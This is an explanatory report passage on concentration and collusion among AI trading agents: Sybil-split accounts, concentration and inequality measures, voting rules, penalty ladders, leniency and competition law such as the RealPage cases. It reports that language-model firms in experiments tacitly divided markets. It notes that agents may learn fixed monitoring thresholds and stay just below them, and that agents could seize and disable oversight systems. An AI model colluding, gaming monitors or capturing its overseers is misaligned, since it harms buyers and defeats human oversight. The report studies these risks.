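Grouping by behaviour alone was unreliable. It raised the index by 42% to 143% depending on the settings, and by 63% to 189% depending only on how the software broke ties. At one setting, it split one operator's five accounts across groups and merged two operators that the records list separately. Those two had 17.5% of the top bids between them, so the false merger could have added up to 153 points to the index. The groups still raised the index more than random groups of the same sizes did, so the method was detecting something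 real. A regulator that uses it should publish a range instead of a single figure.

AI agents' accounts would probably be harder to group, because the funding links that Xiong and colleagues traced can also join strangers.

Even a correct count doesn't show that anyone has been harmed. A market with two equal translators has an index of 5,000 whether they charge the competitive price of 6 cents or the monopoly price of 8. Ten equal sellers in a cartel have an index of only 1,000. The count is most useful for deciding which markets to investigate and whether a remedy should target an agreement or a single owner.

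### Measuring inequality when people can split their wealth

Researchers also use measures of inequality to judge whether a few people control a digital market. The best known is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. For k accounts, it is the sum of the absolute differences in wealth across all ordered pairs of accounts, divided by 2k times the total wealth.

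Critics of Bitcoin have cited a Gini coefficient of 0.88, higher than any country's. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) argues that such figures are unreliable because accounts don't correspond one-to-one with people. A website that Bitcoin's creator started advises users to take a new address for every payment they receive.

Counting each account as a separate trader can make the Gini coefficient too high or too low. If two people have 10 coins each, the coefficient is 0. If one of them moves a coin to a second account, the accounts hold 10, 9 and 1, and the calculated coefficient rises to 36 ÷ 120 = 0.3, although neither person's wealth has changed. If one person has 18 coins and another has 2, the true coefficient is 0.4. When the richer person spreads the 18 coins over nine accounts, all ten accounts hold 2 coins and the calculated coefficient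 falls to 0.

Yaish and colleagues attribute the increase in the first example to the transfer principle, which says that inequality must fall when a richer person gives money to a poorer one without ending up the poorer of the two. That explanation is incomplete, because the Herfindahl index also follows this principle but falls from 5,000 to 4,550 in the same example. When people split their accounts, the Herfindahl index can only end up too low, whereas the Gini coefficient can end up too high or too low.

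The researchers then prove that no measure can follow the transfer principle and also be Sybil-proof, meaning that its value stays the same however people divide their wealth among accounts. Suppose one person owns everything and uses two accounts. A Sybil-proof measure must give the same result whether the wealth is split 50–50 or 90–10, but the transfer principle requires a higher result for 90–10. A Sybil-proof measure can depend only on the total amount of wealth. If it also gives the same result whether wealth is counted in dollars or cents, it must give every economy the same score.

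Ratings have a similar problem. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation score can be Sybil-proof if it treats all accounts alike. Some scores that treat accounts differently, for example by starting from a few trusted accounts, can be Sybil-proof.

A better formula therefore won't solve the problem without some information about ownership, but partial information can help. If an auditor knew that no operator had more than two of the ten equal accounts in the earlier example, they could conclude that the Herfindahl index was between 1,000 and 2,000. Yaish and colleagues leave measures that tolerate a limited number of fake accounts to future work.

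### Caps and votes

A marketplace might try to prevent concentration by limiting each account to 10% of sales. An operator with 50% could comply by opening four more accounts and dividing its sales evenly among all five. The operator would have as much power as before, but the market would look more competitive than it is.

Rewards for each account encourage one trader to open many. Yaish and colleagues describe "airdrop farmers", who do this to collect the tokens that some platforms give to new users. Some of these tokens carry votes on how the platform is run, so farmers can use free accounts to gain control over it.

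Voting rules matter because traders in a decentralised marketplace may have to decide on fees, caps and trusted accounts themselves. Suppose one operator has 90 credits and ten others have 1 credit each. They could use one vote per account, one vote per credit (voting by stake) or quadratic voting, in which n votes cost n² credits. This lets people with strong views cast more votes, but each extra vote costs more than the last. The table shows the large operator's share of the vote under each rule if it keeps its credits in one account or spreads them over 90.

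| Rule | Share with one account | Share with 90 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per account | 9% | 90% |
| Quadratic voting | 49% | 90% |
| One vote per credit | 90% | 90% |

Voting by stake gives the operator no reason to split, but only because it already has 90% of the votes. The other two rules are fairer if everyone uses one account, but they lose that advantage if accounts are free. With quadratic voting, 100 credits buy 10 votes in one account, but 100 votes if split evenly across a hundred accounts.

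Charging for accounts has limited effect because voters with many credits can still gain votes by splitting their credits between accounts. If each account costs c credits, a voter with B credits can cast √(B − c) votes from one account or √(2 × (B − 2c)) from two. Two accounts give more votes whenever c is less than a third of B. A fee of 34 credits would stop someone with 100 credits from gaining by splitting, but someone with 10,000 could open 147 accounts and cast about 857 votes instead of 100. Anyone with fewer than 34 credits couldn't vote.

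### An impossibility result

*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a similar dilemma affects blockchains themselves. It studies nodes, the computers that earn rewards for adding blocks to a ledger. A node's influence depends on a resource such as computing power or money.

Under one definition, a blockchain is decentralised if at least m participants run nodes and the most powerful has no more than 1 + ε times the power of the participant at the δth percentile. For example, if m is 1,000, ε is 9 and δ is 15, at least 1,000 participants must run nodes, and the most powerful can have at most ten times the power of the one at the 15th percentile.

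A reward system will lead to this outcome if enough nodes earn a profit, participants do not gain by pooling their resources in fewer nodes or by splitting them among more, and the gap between rich and poor nodes shrinks to the target.

Rewards based on the square root of a node's resources help small nodes catch up and discourage pooling, but they encourage splitting for the same reason that quadratic voting does. The blockchain could discourage splitting by paying out less as the number of nodes grows, but participants would then gain by pooling.

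If accounts are free, only rewards proportional to resources discourage both pooling resources and splitting them across accounts. But under that rule a participant with 90% of the resources also earns 90% of the rewards on average, so the gap closes only by luck. Kwon and colleagues calculated the chance of this for a case where one round's reward could add at most a tenth of the richest participant's starting resources. If the participant at the chosen percentile started with a ten-thousandth of the richest participant's resources, the chance that the two would ever become equal was less than about 1 in 100,000. Real gaps can be larger; in one Bitcoin mining pool, the median miner had roughly a sixteen-thousandth of the largest miner's computing power.

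Kwon and colleagues' solution is a Sybil cost, which makes running two nodes more expensive for one person than for two people running one each. A flat fee per node doesn't qualify because two nodes cost the same whether one person or two people run them. The only method they know of is to have a trusted third party check identities, which conflicts with the aim of having no central authority.

The result applies less directly to trade between agents. It assumes that rewards depend on resources and that participants reinvest those rewards, but a small translator can overtake a large one by offering better work. A market can also be competitive when its sellers differ in size, as long as enough of them are independent. The dilemma is more serious for the votes that set a marketplace's rules and for the ledger that records its payments.

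### Giving each person one credential

Many blockchains use money or computing power as a substitute for identity, but both are poor ways to count people. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of posing as many participants over a long period. If the owner of a resource can divide, transfer and reuse it, one purchase can support many accounts indefinitely.

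Suppose a marketplace requires a refundable deposit of $10 per account. An operator posing as 100 traders must deposit $1,000 once, and each further year costs it only the interest that money could have earned elsewhere. If a person instead had to complete a one-minute task for each account every day, 100 accounts would require more than 600 hours of work a year, and the total work would keep rising with both time and the number of accounts.

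Proof of personhood tries to give each human exactly one credential. Tomašev and colleagues recommend it for any scheme that gives resources to individuals. They mention BrightID, which relies on people vouching for one another, and Worldcoin, which scans the iris. Another approach is the "pseudonym party", where people collect their credentials in person at the same time, so nobody can collect two in different places.

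*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) objects that this doesn't work for AI agents, which have no bodies and cost almost nothing to copy. It notes that no current standard ensures that AI voters are distinct, and suggests that identity might instead rest on a model's technical fingerprint, a statement from its operator or a deposit.

The objection holds for agents, but a marketplace could count their operators instead. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes giving each person one root credential and tying all of that person's agents to it, so that others can see which agents belong to the same person. An operator could still run a hundred translators, but they would share one vote and count as one trader in the Herfindahl index.

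Maleki and colleagues point out that such systems lose their guarantee if people can sell or share credentials, or if automated agents can produce them. An operator could, for example, pay 99 strangers for the use of their credentials. Firms are another difficulty because an iris scan cannot identify a company, and a company with 500 employees might register its agents under all 500 names.

Counting independent traders also conflicts with privacy. Tomašev and colleagues propose cryptographic proofs that would stop outsiders linking an agent's dealings over time, which protects its user but also hides common ownership. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* summarises work by Friedman and Resnick that may offer a compromise. They showed how cryptography can give people free pseudonyms that they cannot replace. A marketplace that issued one to each person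 could count its traders without knowing their names, though someone would still have to check that nobody received two.

### Shared computers, pools and models

The number of independent operators can still overstate the number of independent decisions. In a Bitcoin mining pool, thousands of people contribute computing power, but the pool's operator runs the node. Kwon and colleagues therefore attribute all of the pool's "effective power" to its operator. Maleki and colleagues cite research that found the four largest pools routinely controlled more than half of Bitcoin's computing power. They also report that one service, Lido, controlled about 30% of the money staked to secure Ethereum in 2023.

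The same idea applies to trading agents. If ten independent translators let one pricing service set their prices, the market has ten suppliers but only one decision-maker on price. An analyst should count the parties that control the decision being studied, and these may differ for prices, quality and votes.

Sharing a language model is a weaker connection. Suppose that, of ten operators with equal market shares, six use one model supplier, three use a second and one uses a third. The Herfindahl index is 1,000 by operator and 60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600 by supplier. The supplier index reasonably measures how much the market depends on a few suppliers, for instance if one raises its fees or has an outage. It would exaggerate the loss of price competition, because agents that shared a model in Xu and colleagues' experiment had only slightly correlated bids. But Xu and colleagues warn that when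 a shared model does make bids more alike, the supplier could benefit instead of the bidders.

Unequal access to computing power and good models could also make a market more concentrated. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users. They fear a cycle in which wealthy people buy better agents, earn more from them and buy better ones still. This is plausible, but a more expensive agent isn't always a better trader. Karten and colleagues found that model size was a poor predictor of performance in their simulated markets.

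### Equal budgets for agents

To counter these advantages, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of an agent currency. Users' agents would then bid for shared resources such as computing power, private data and priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" counts the outcome of such an auction as fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

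Suppose three users have 100 credits each, and the shared pool contains 20 hours of computing time and 10 priority slots. Two users want only computing time and the third wants only slots. The price settles at 10 credits per hour and 10 credits per slot. The first two users get 10 hours each and the third gets all 10 slots, so nobody envies anyone else.

The auction fails if one user can claim several budgets. If one of the two users who want computing time registers four times, that user has 400 credits and the other has 100. The price rises to 25 credits an hour, so the dishonest user gets 16 hours and the honest one gets 4. Tomašev and colleagues therefore pair the scheme with proof of personhood.

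The researchers acknowledge that equal budgets also don't guarantee equal bargaining power. An agent that can predict when demand will be low could buy twice as much computing time at half the price. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would get nothing without a separate arrangement. Equal shares can also reduce the total benefit if one user could do far more with the computing time than another, a loss that economists call the "price of fairness".

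It is also unclear who should receive a budget, since some agents represent individuals and others organisations. One budget per organisation would reward firms for creating subsidiaries, while one per employee would favour large firms. If users could buy agent currency with ordinary money, the wealthy would soon regain their advantage. Tomašev and colleagues think some exchange between the two currencies may be necessary, but want rules to keep it from defeating the agent currency's purpose.

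The proposal also assumes a shared pool of computing power to divide. A government or university could auction time on its own computers this way, but in a decentralised marketplace most computing power belongs to private operators, who would need a reason to accept a currency that everyone receives for free.

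## Sanctions and market rules built into the marketplace

A decentralised marketplace has no staff to close a cheating seller's account, but its protocols can hold deposits, deduct fines and limit what sellers learn about one another. Some of these measures punish a seller after a test has flagged it, while others make collusion harder to sustain.

### A published ladder of penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic penalties in the market that Lin and colleagues had used, where two firms tended to divide two goods between them. Each firm ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

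Before trading starts, the marketplace publishes a file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between them. A firm begins as active and can then receive a warning, fines and finally a suspension, during which it produces nothing. Under the same rules, warnings expire, and a fined firm can earn a credit towards reinstatement with two clean rounds in a row.

Each round has five steps:

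1. Each firm receives a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.
2. The firms choose how much of each good to produce.
3. A monitor, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, checks the public market data. It opens a case if the firms change their output together, if their quantities stay unusually similar, if one firm dominates a good or if a firm makes mostly one good.
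4. A controller looks up the penalty that the file allows for that case and applies it. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
5. The controller adds the evidence and the penalty to a permanent log. Each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the rule file, so an auditor can check which rules were in force.

The researchers compared these enforced rules with no rules and with a written prohibition. The prohibition barred firms from restricting output or dividing the market and included a warning that they might be monitored, but it carried no penalties. Each condition had 90 runs, and each run received a collusion score, or "tier", from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

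| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs scored 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs scored 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Lowest and highest average among the six pairs | 2.8–3.6 | 2.4–3.6 | 1.5–2.1 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the average tier for all six pairs. The prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the tier from 3.2 to 2.4 for two Grok firms but raised it from 2.9 to 3.6 for two GPT firms.

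Other experiments suggest that instructions can help reduce collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents responded to a simple instruction to avoid tacit collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that a written warning to agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. The effect may depend on the model and the wording. But in an open marketplace, operators write their own agents' instructions and can leave out any warning.

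### What the experiment measured

The tier is calculated without prices, from how far one firm dominates each good and how far each firm specialises, compared with the competitive outcome. Under competition, each firm would make about 47 units of the good it produces cheaply and 27 of the other. If the firms cut these quantities to 38 and 22, the price would rise from 63 to the monopoly level of 70, but the tier would be 0 because their shares would barely change. Firms in Lin and colleagues' experiment often settled on about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. The tier would then be 4, although the price would be 57.5, below the competitive price.

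The monitor used the same two measures, and its notices told firms to diversify. The experiment therefore shows that penalties can stop firms from dividing a market, but not that buyers paid less. Lower profits don't show that either, because fines account for part of the drop. The paper's measure of excess profit also appears to compare profit from a whole run with competitive profit from a single round.

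The rules also needed frequent enforcement. The controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms 12 times and refused another 244 suspensions because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

The simulation leaves out several problems that real marketplaces would have. The experiment had no group of firms known to be honest, so it gives no false-positive rate. A firm that specialised because it could make one good cheaply would have looked as if it were colluding. Neither firm could leave and return under a new name, and the two firms were known to be separate. The researchers also chose the penalties by trying several versions in the same kind of market, although they collected new data for the final comparison. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just inside fixed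 thresholds, and call for tests with more than two firms and with direct messages.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that the marketplace detects and punishes the collusion, S is the resulting loss and Δπ is the gain from colluding. If a seller gains $100 by colluding and has a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty matches the gain at $500, so the penalty must be higher than that.

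Penalty calculations must measure the gain from collusion and the chance of detection over the same period. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the gain from one round with the chance of detection over a monitoring window, which may be longer. If a cartel gains $100 a round for ten rounds and has a 20% chance of being caught in that time, the penalty must exceed $1,000 divided by 0.2, or $5,000.

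In the market studied, a firm would earn about $1,444 a round under competition and $1,800 if each firm had a full monopoly of one good, a gain of $356. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which deters the firm only if the chance of being fined is at least 56%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough to deter it.

Punishing honest sellers by mistake weakens deterrence because it reduces what a seller gains by being honest. If the monitor punishes honest sellers with probability f, the condition becomes (p − f) × S ≥ Δπ. With p at 20% and f at 5%, deterring a gain of $100 requires a penalty of about $667, and each honest seller loses about $33 on average.

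The larger problem is collecting fines. The simulated controller could deduct any fine from a firm's profits, but a decentralised marketplace can take only what it already holds. An anonymous seller with a $10 deposit can lose only the deposit and the value of its account's reputation. If the reputation is worth nothing and the chance of detection is 20%, the deposit deters only misconduct that would earn the seller $2 or less.

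Each translator in the earlier example earns an extra $40 a day when both charge 8 cents instead of 6. If an auditor checks once a month and catches 20% of cartels, the deposit would have to exceed $40 × 30 ÷ 0.2 = $6,000. An honest newcomer would have to deposit the same amount before selling its first translation. Tying the deposit to recent sales would be fairer to newcomers, but an operator could then keep each deposit small by spreading its sales over many accounts.

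Penalties can also depend on prices directly, with no finding of collusion. Garra deducted the damages that a colluding seller could expect to pay, which brought prices close to the competitive level. In *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, Chica and colleagues (2024) penalised Q-learning programs for charging more than the market average. Without the penalty, their measure of collusion was above 0.7 in the two markets they used for this test. It fell towards zero as the penalty grew, but the right size of penalty depended on the market.

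Two translators that both charge 8 cents would pay no penalty under the second scheme, because neither is above the average. But if one cut its price to 6.5 cents, the average would drop to 7.25 cents and the other would owe a penalty on the 0.75 cents above it. The scheme therefore pushes sellers to follow price cuts. It would also penalise a translator whose higher price reflected better work.

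### Rewarding the seller that breaks ranks

Competition authorities often give immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by reporting the other manufacturers in the European truck cartel. The paper suggests a similar arrangement for AI agents, with smaller rewards for those that report later.

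Smaller penalties can deter collusion when sellers fear that their partners will report them. Suppose the marketplace detects 20% of cartels by itself, and a seller thinks there is an independent 30% chance that its partner will report it. The total risk of being caught is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%, so the penalty needed to deter collusion that would gain the seller $100 falls from $500 to about $227.

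Immunity is less useful against tacit collusion, since a seller that has learned to keep its price high may have no agreement to report. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents could file false reports against rivals, and that checking these reports could be expensive. Immunity also gives little incentive to an agent that its operator can reset or replace.

*Combating Algorithmic Collusion* (Banerjee, 2023) proposes a reward that doesn't require a confession. The marketplace promises to compensate the first seller to cut its price if the others retaliate. For example, the translator that cuts its price to 6.5 cents earns $405 a day, but its profit would fall to $315 if its rival responded by charging 6 cents. The marketplace would then pay it the $90 difference. Because retaliation no longer hurts the seller that cut its price, the threat of retaliation can no longer hold the cartel together.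 If the promise works as intended, sellers compete from the start and the marketplace never has to pay.

In Banerjee's main simulations, where sellers had equal costs, this protection lowered the prices that deep-learning programs charged. But sellers could stage a price war to collect the payment. If one operator owned both translators, it could charge 6.5 cents through one account and 6 cents through the other. The accounts would earn $315 and $340, and the marketplace would add $90. The total of $745 is more than the $720 the operator could earn at the monopoly price. Buyers would benefit from the lower prices, but someone would have to fund the subsidy every day. Two separate sellers could do the same and take turns claiming the payment. The promise is therefore safe only if the marketplace can identify who owns the accounts and recognise staged retaliation.

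### Giving sellers less information

Since a cartel depends on noticing price cuts quickly, a marketplace could also delay the release of prices. In the earlier example with four sellers and a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of three rounds was enough to break the cartel.

The delay has to be much longer if sellers are patient or change their prices often. Breaking up the same cartel takes a delay of 29 rounds at a discount factor of 0.99 and 288 rounds at 0.999. For agents that reprice every minute, these delays are about half an hour and almost five hours.

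Publishing just the average price can hide individual price cuts, but only when there are many sellers. If there are two translators and the published average is 7.25 cents, the one charging 8 can work out that its rival charges 6.5. If there are 20, one translator's cut from 8 to 6.5 cents lowers the average by less than a tenth of a cent.

There is some evidence that limiting what competitors know about each other can reduce collusion. Keppo and colleagues' agents raised prices much less when one of them had less access to its rival's past prices. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they had not committed to. They also recommend sealed bids, because a cartel member can then undercut the others without being detected until after the auction.

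Hiding prices would be difficult in today's agent markets. Payments appear on the public ledger almost at once, so the marketplace would have to conceal them or settle them in batches. A seller could also pose as a customer and ask its rival for an x402 quote. Even if the marketplace prevented both, a seller that suddenly lost most of its customers could guess why. Hiding past prices also makes it harder for buyers to compare sellers and for outsiders to look for collusion. The marketplace could give auditors the full records, but it would then need a trusted party to hold them.

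### Sellers that keep competing

A cartel can also fail because one seller refuses to join. Adding an active new entrant had a larger effect than either of Garra's other two measures, the warning and the expected damages. It pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for a market with such an entrant. Buyers benefit at first, but sellers may not be able to afford those prices for long.

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, studied a related case mathematically. In their model, N sellers have no costs, the highest possible price is 1, and the cheapest seller wins every customer. The sellers' strategies can initially support a price of 1. One existing seller then switches to a no-regret strategy, under which its best-in-hindsight regret shrinks to zero. If the seller's profit was no higher than the median, the market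 price falls to at most a constant multiple of

(1 + ln N) ÷ N.

Without the constant, this is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. The price falls because a no-regret seller would quickly undercut high prices. If undercutting had paid well, the seller would not have settled for its low profit under the original strategies.

When M sellers switch, the price falls to at most about M ÷ e^(M−1), whatever the others do. This limit is 0.74 with two such sellers, 0.41 with three and 0.09 with five. To keep prices low, a marketplace would therefore do better to attract several independent competitors than to rely on one.

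The result for a single seller has two exceptions. If the most profitable seller switches, the price can stay close to 1, because the others' threats may never have constrained that seller. The price can also stay high if the remaining agents notice the switch and change their strategies, as language models that read recent prices and adjust their plans might do. Collina and colleagues conclude that auditors may lower prices more by enforcing no-regret behaviour among less profitable sellers than by concentrating on the most profitable ones.

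Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile phone market as a real case of successful entry. Three companies had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched low-cost brands to protect their market share.

Free registration makes it easy to enter an agent marketplace, but a newcomer has no reputation. It may also run on the same model as the existing sellers and so could match their price, or it may be another account of a cartel member. A marketplace could fund a competing seller of its own, but it would have to cover any losses and might favour that seller in its rankings.

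### Verified owners and emergency brakes

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) combines many of these measures. The paper is mainly about the risk that a network of ordinary agents might together match the full range of human abilities, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), without anyone noticing. Several of its proposals would also apply to collusion.

Their identity rule would require every agent, including those created by other agents, to have a permanent cryptographic identity tied to the verified legal identity of its owner in a central directory. This would address the main weakness of deposits, because a court could pursue an owner for more than its account contains. The rule shares the drawbacks of other legal identity checks, including the loss of anonymity.

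The deposit rule would require agents to put money into escrow before taking on high-stakes work. If an independent AI overseer found that an agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or an insurance pool. An overseer can more easily determine that a translation agent lost a client's document than that it set its price as part of a cartel, so deposits may work better against fraud than against collusion.

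They also propose circuit breakers, which would slow or stop trading when activity passed a risk threshold. The marketplace might first raise fees or limit requests for a few very active agents, and could ultimately pause all non-essential trade. This could contain a sudden flood of fake payments, but a cartel with steady prices would probably not trigger the breakers.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to learn fixed thresholds and stay just below them, so they want the thresholds to be secret and change over time. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead publish everything. Their file allows relief from penalties only if the Herfindahl index for a good, on a scale from 0 to 1, is no higher than 0.65. A firm that knows this can supply up to 77% of the good and still qualify. But if thresholds are secret, a fined seller cannot tell whether it broke a rule or someone invented one. A compromise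 would be to publish a sealed record of the thresholds before trading and open it afterwards, so that sellers could check past fines without knowing the limits in advance.

No one has tested this full set of measures in a working market, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of them still need development.

### Who controls the monitor

Every penalty depends on someone who chooses the thresholds, runs the monitor and can change the rules. If traders choose that person by voting with their credits, an operator with most of the credits decides who will police its own agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the system and disable it or use it against others.

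A monitor controlled by a cartel could do more harm than having no monitor. If two large translators in a cartel charge 8 cents and a newcomer charges 6, the monitor could ignore the cartel's prices and accuse the newcomer of manipulation. Under the penalties in the *Institutional AI* experiment, repeated fines could take all of the newcomer's profit. The cartel could then punish competitors through the marketplace's fines and would no longer need a price war.

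A public log offers some protection if the rules and market data are open, because anyone can then rerun the monitor's calculations, find fines that the rules don't support and point out cases it ignored. But rerunning the calculations won't expose unfair rules, and outsiders can't check evidence such as private messages or confidential ownership records.

Idowu and colleagues recommend separating the people who build and run agents from those who set detection thresholds, bringing in outside auditors, and regularly replacing overseers. Tomašev and colleagues similarly call for several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene. A marketplace could, for instance, require three of five monitors to agree before it seizes a deposit. This would prevent one corrupt monitor from punishing a rival, but it would not stop an operator that secretly controlled three monitors. The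 marketplace would therefore need to verify who owned its monitors as carefully as who owned its sellers.

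## Competition law and the question of who is responsible

A marketplace can collect a fine only from the seller's funds that it already holds, but a court can collect from anything the seller's operator owns. In the United States, individuals who fix prices can also go to prison for up to ten years. But a court must first find that somebody broke the law, and charging a high price is usually legal.

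### Why the law targets agreements

Judges are badly placed to decide what a price should be. To rule that two translators should have charged 6 cents instead of 8, a court would need to know their costs and their customers' demand. A high price can also reflect better work or a shortage, and it attracts new sellers.

Deciding what a court should order is also hard. The law professor Donald Turner argued in 1962 that rivals should not be liable merely for taking each other's likely reactions into account, because no sensible seller could obey an order to ignore its competitors. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high by relying on one another's restraint have in effect agreed to do so, and can choose to stop.

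Courts have mostly followed Turner. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even if nobody promises anything. EU law allows action against a dominant firm for excessive prices, but such cases are rare.

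Both bans require at least two independent parties, so neither covers an operator that secretly runs ten of a market's twelve accounts. A US prosecutor would have to use monopoly law instead, and show that the operator kept rivals out by improper means. The European Commission would have to show that the operator was dominant, which an 80% share of sales would normally establish, and that it had abused its position.

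### Operators that agree

The simplest case is two operators who agree by email to charge 8 cents and program their agents to do it. US prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the operators knowingly joined an agreement to fix prices, but they don't have to show that prices rose. The European Commission, which can fine firms but not imprison anyone, doesn't have to show this either once it has proved such an agreement.

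*AI and collusion* (2026), a paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a 2016 case against two online poster sellers who had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA calls such conduct "unambiguously illegal", and few scholars would disagree. Scholars are less certain how much software helps keep a cartel together.

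### Rivals that share a pricing supplier

The law is less settled when rivals never speak but use the same pricing service. The US Department of Justice (DOJ) brought the leading case against RealPage, the rent-software company. DOJ's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says landlords allegedly broke Section 1 by sharing confidential data through the software, including new leases and occupancy forecasts. They also allegedly broke it by agreeing to align their prices, which they did by adopting a product they knew would move rents together.

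On this view, landlords don't need to contact one another, because each has an agreement with RealPage. DOJ's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes. The statement alleges that Willow Bridge understood the software's likely effect and that the participating landlords together had enough market power to harm renters. Market power matters because US courts usually judge information sharing by its effects.

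US courts have disagreed about shared pricing software. In 2023, a Tennessee judge decided to weigh the effects of RealPage's software, while in 2024 a judge in Washington state treated similar claims against another supplier, Yardi, as ordinary price fixing. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), an appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels had not pooled confidential data and were free to ignore the software's recommendations. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, says the question is whether a company knowingly feeds confidential data into a system that influences its competitors' decisions.

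In the EU, the Commission must show that the firms knew about the common scheme and went along with it. The leading judgment, *Eturas* (2016), concerned Lithuanian travel agents whose shared booking system capped customers' discounts at 3%. According to Mondaq, travel agents that knew about the cap could be liable without an explicit agreement. Suppliers can be liable too. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the EU's highest court upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped run cartels in markets where it sold nothing.

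The main disagreement is over software that aligns prices without sharing firms' confidential information. Freshfields' *EU steps up on algorithmic pricing cartels* suggests that enforcement may increasingly focus on how shared pricing systems work, even where there is no explicit agreement. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, refers to "so-called" algorithmic collusion and asks for safe harbours, rules that set out what firms can do without risking a lawsuit.

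### What the RealPage settlement changed

RealPage settled with the DOJ in November 2025. Its software can generally use only the landlord's own data and public information when recommending a rent. RealPage can train its models on other landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the DOJ can extend by up to 18 months.

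RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in its deal with the Department of Justice, according to Fortune (2025). Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported in May that a federal judge had approved the deal. WSOC-TV confirmed with North Carolina that the state's own case was still active at that point.

Renters sued separately, and on 15 October 2026 a Tennessee judge approved settlements in which 41 landlords and property managers, who deny breaking the law, will pay $359.9 million. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the lawsuit as settled, but *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, from the Swedish news site Realtid, reports that these settlements don't cover RealPage and that the case against it continues.

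The law firm Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* argues that landlords can carry on mostly as before under RealPage's settlement with the DOJ. That understates the effect of losing competitors' current data, but a similar settlement would do little in a blockchain marketplace. The rent a tenant agrees to pay is normally confidential, whereas anyone can see on the ledger what customers paid a translator. A pricing service could use the latest payments to every rival and still comply with a rule that bans only nonpublic data.

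California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data, with no exception for public data. Using or distributing such a method is illegal if it forms part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting its recommendations. Plaintiffs can now bring a case without alleging facts that tend to rule out independent decisions, but they still have to prove the agreement or coercion.

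New York's law, in force since December 2025, restricts software that combines several landlords' data to recommend rents. A landlord can be liable for using it recklessly. San Francisco passed the first city ban on such software in 2024, and Philadelphia and Minneapolis followed. These rules cover only housing, so of the laws described here, only California's would apply to a translation agent.

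### Agents that reach high prices unaided

Suppose two translation agents both settle on a price of 8 cents without messages, a shared supplier or any instruction to collude. US prosecutors would need evidence of an agreement beyond the matching prices, such as conduct that would make no sense unless the sellers had agreed. EU enforcers don't have to prove an agreement, as Commission official Linsey McCallum noted in remarks reported by MLex. But they do have to show that the firms coordinated, and EU courts accept parallel prices as proof only if there is no other plausible explanation. In this case there is another plausible explanation, because each agent may have learned to expect the other's reactions.

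The UK's market investigations suit this case better, because the CMA can order changes, including the sale of part of a business, without proving that anyone did anything wrong. It would still need an identifiable firm to carry out the order.

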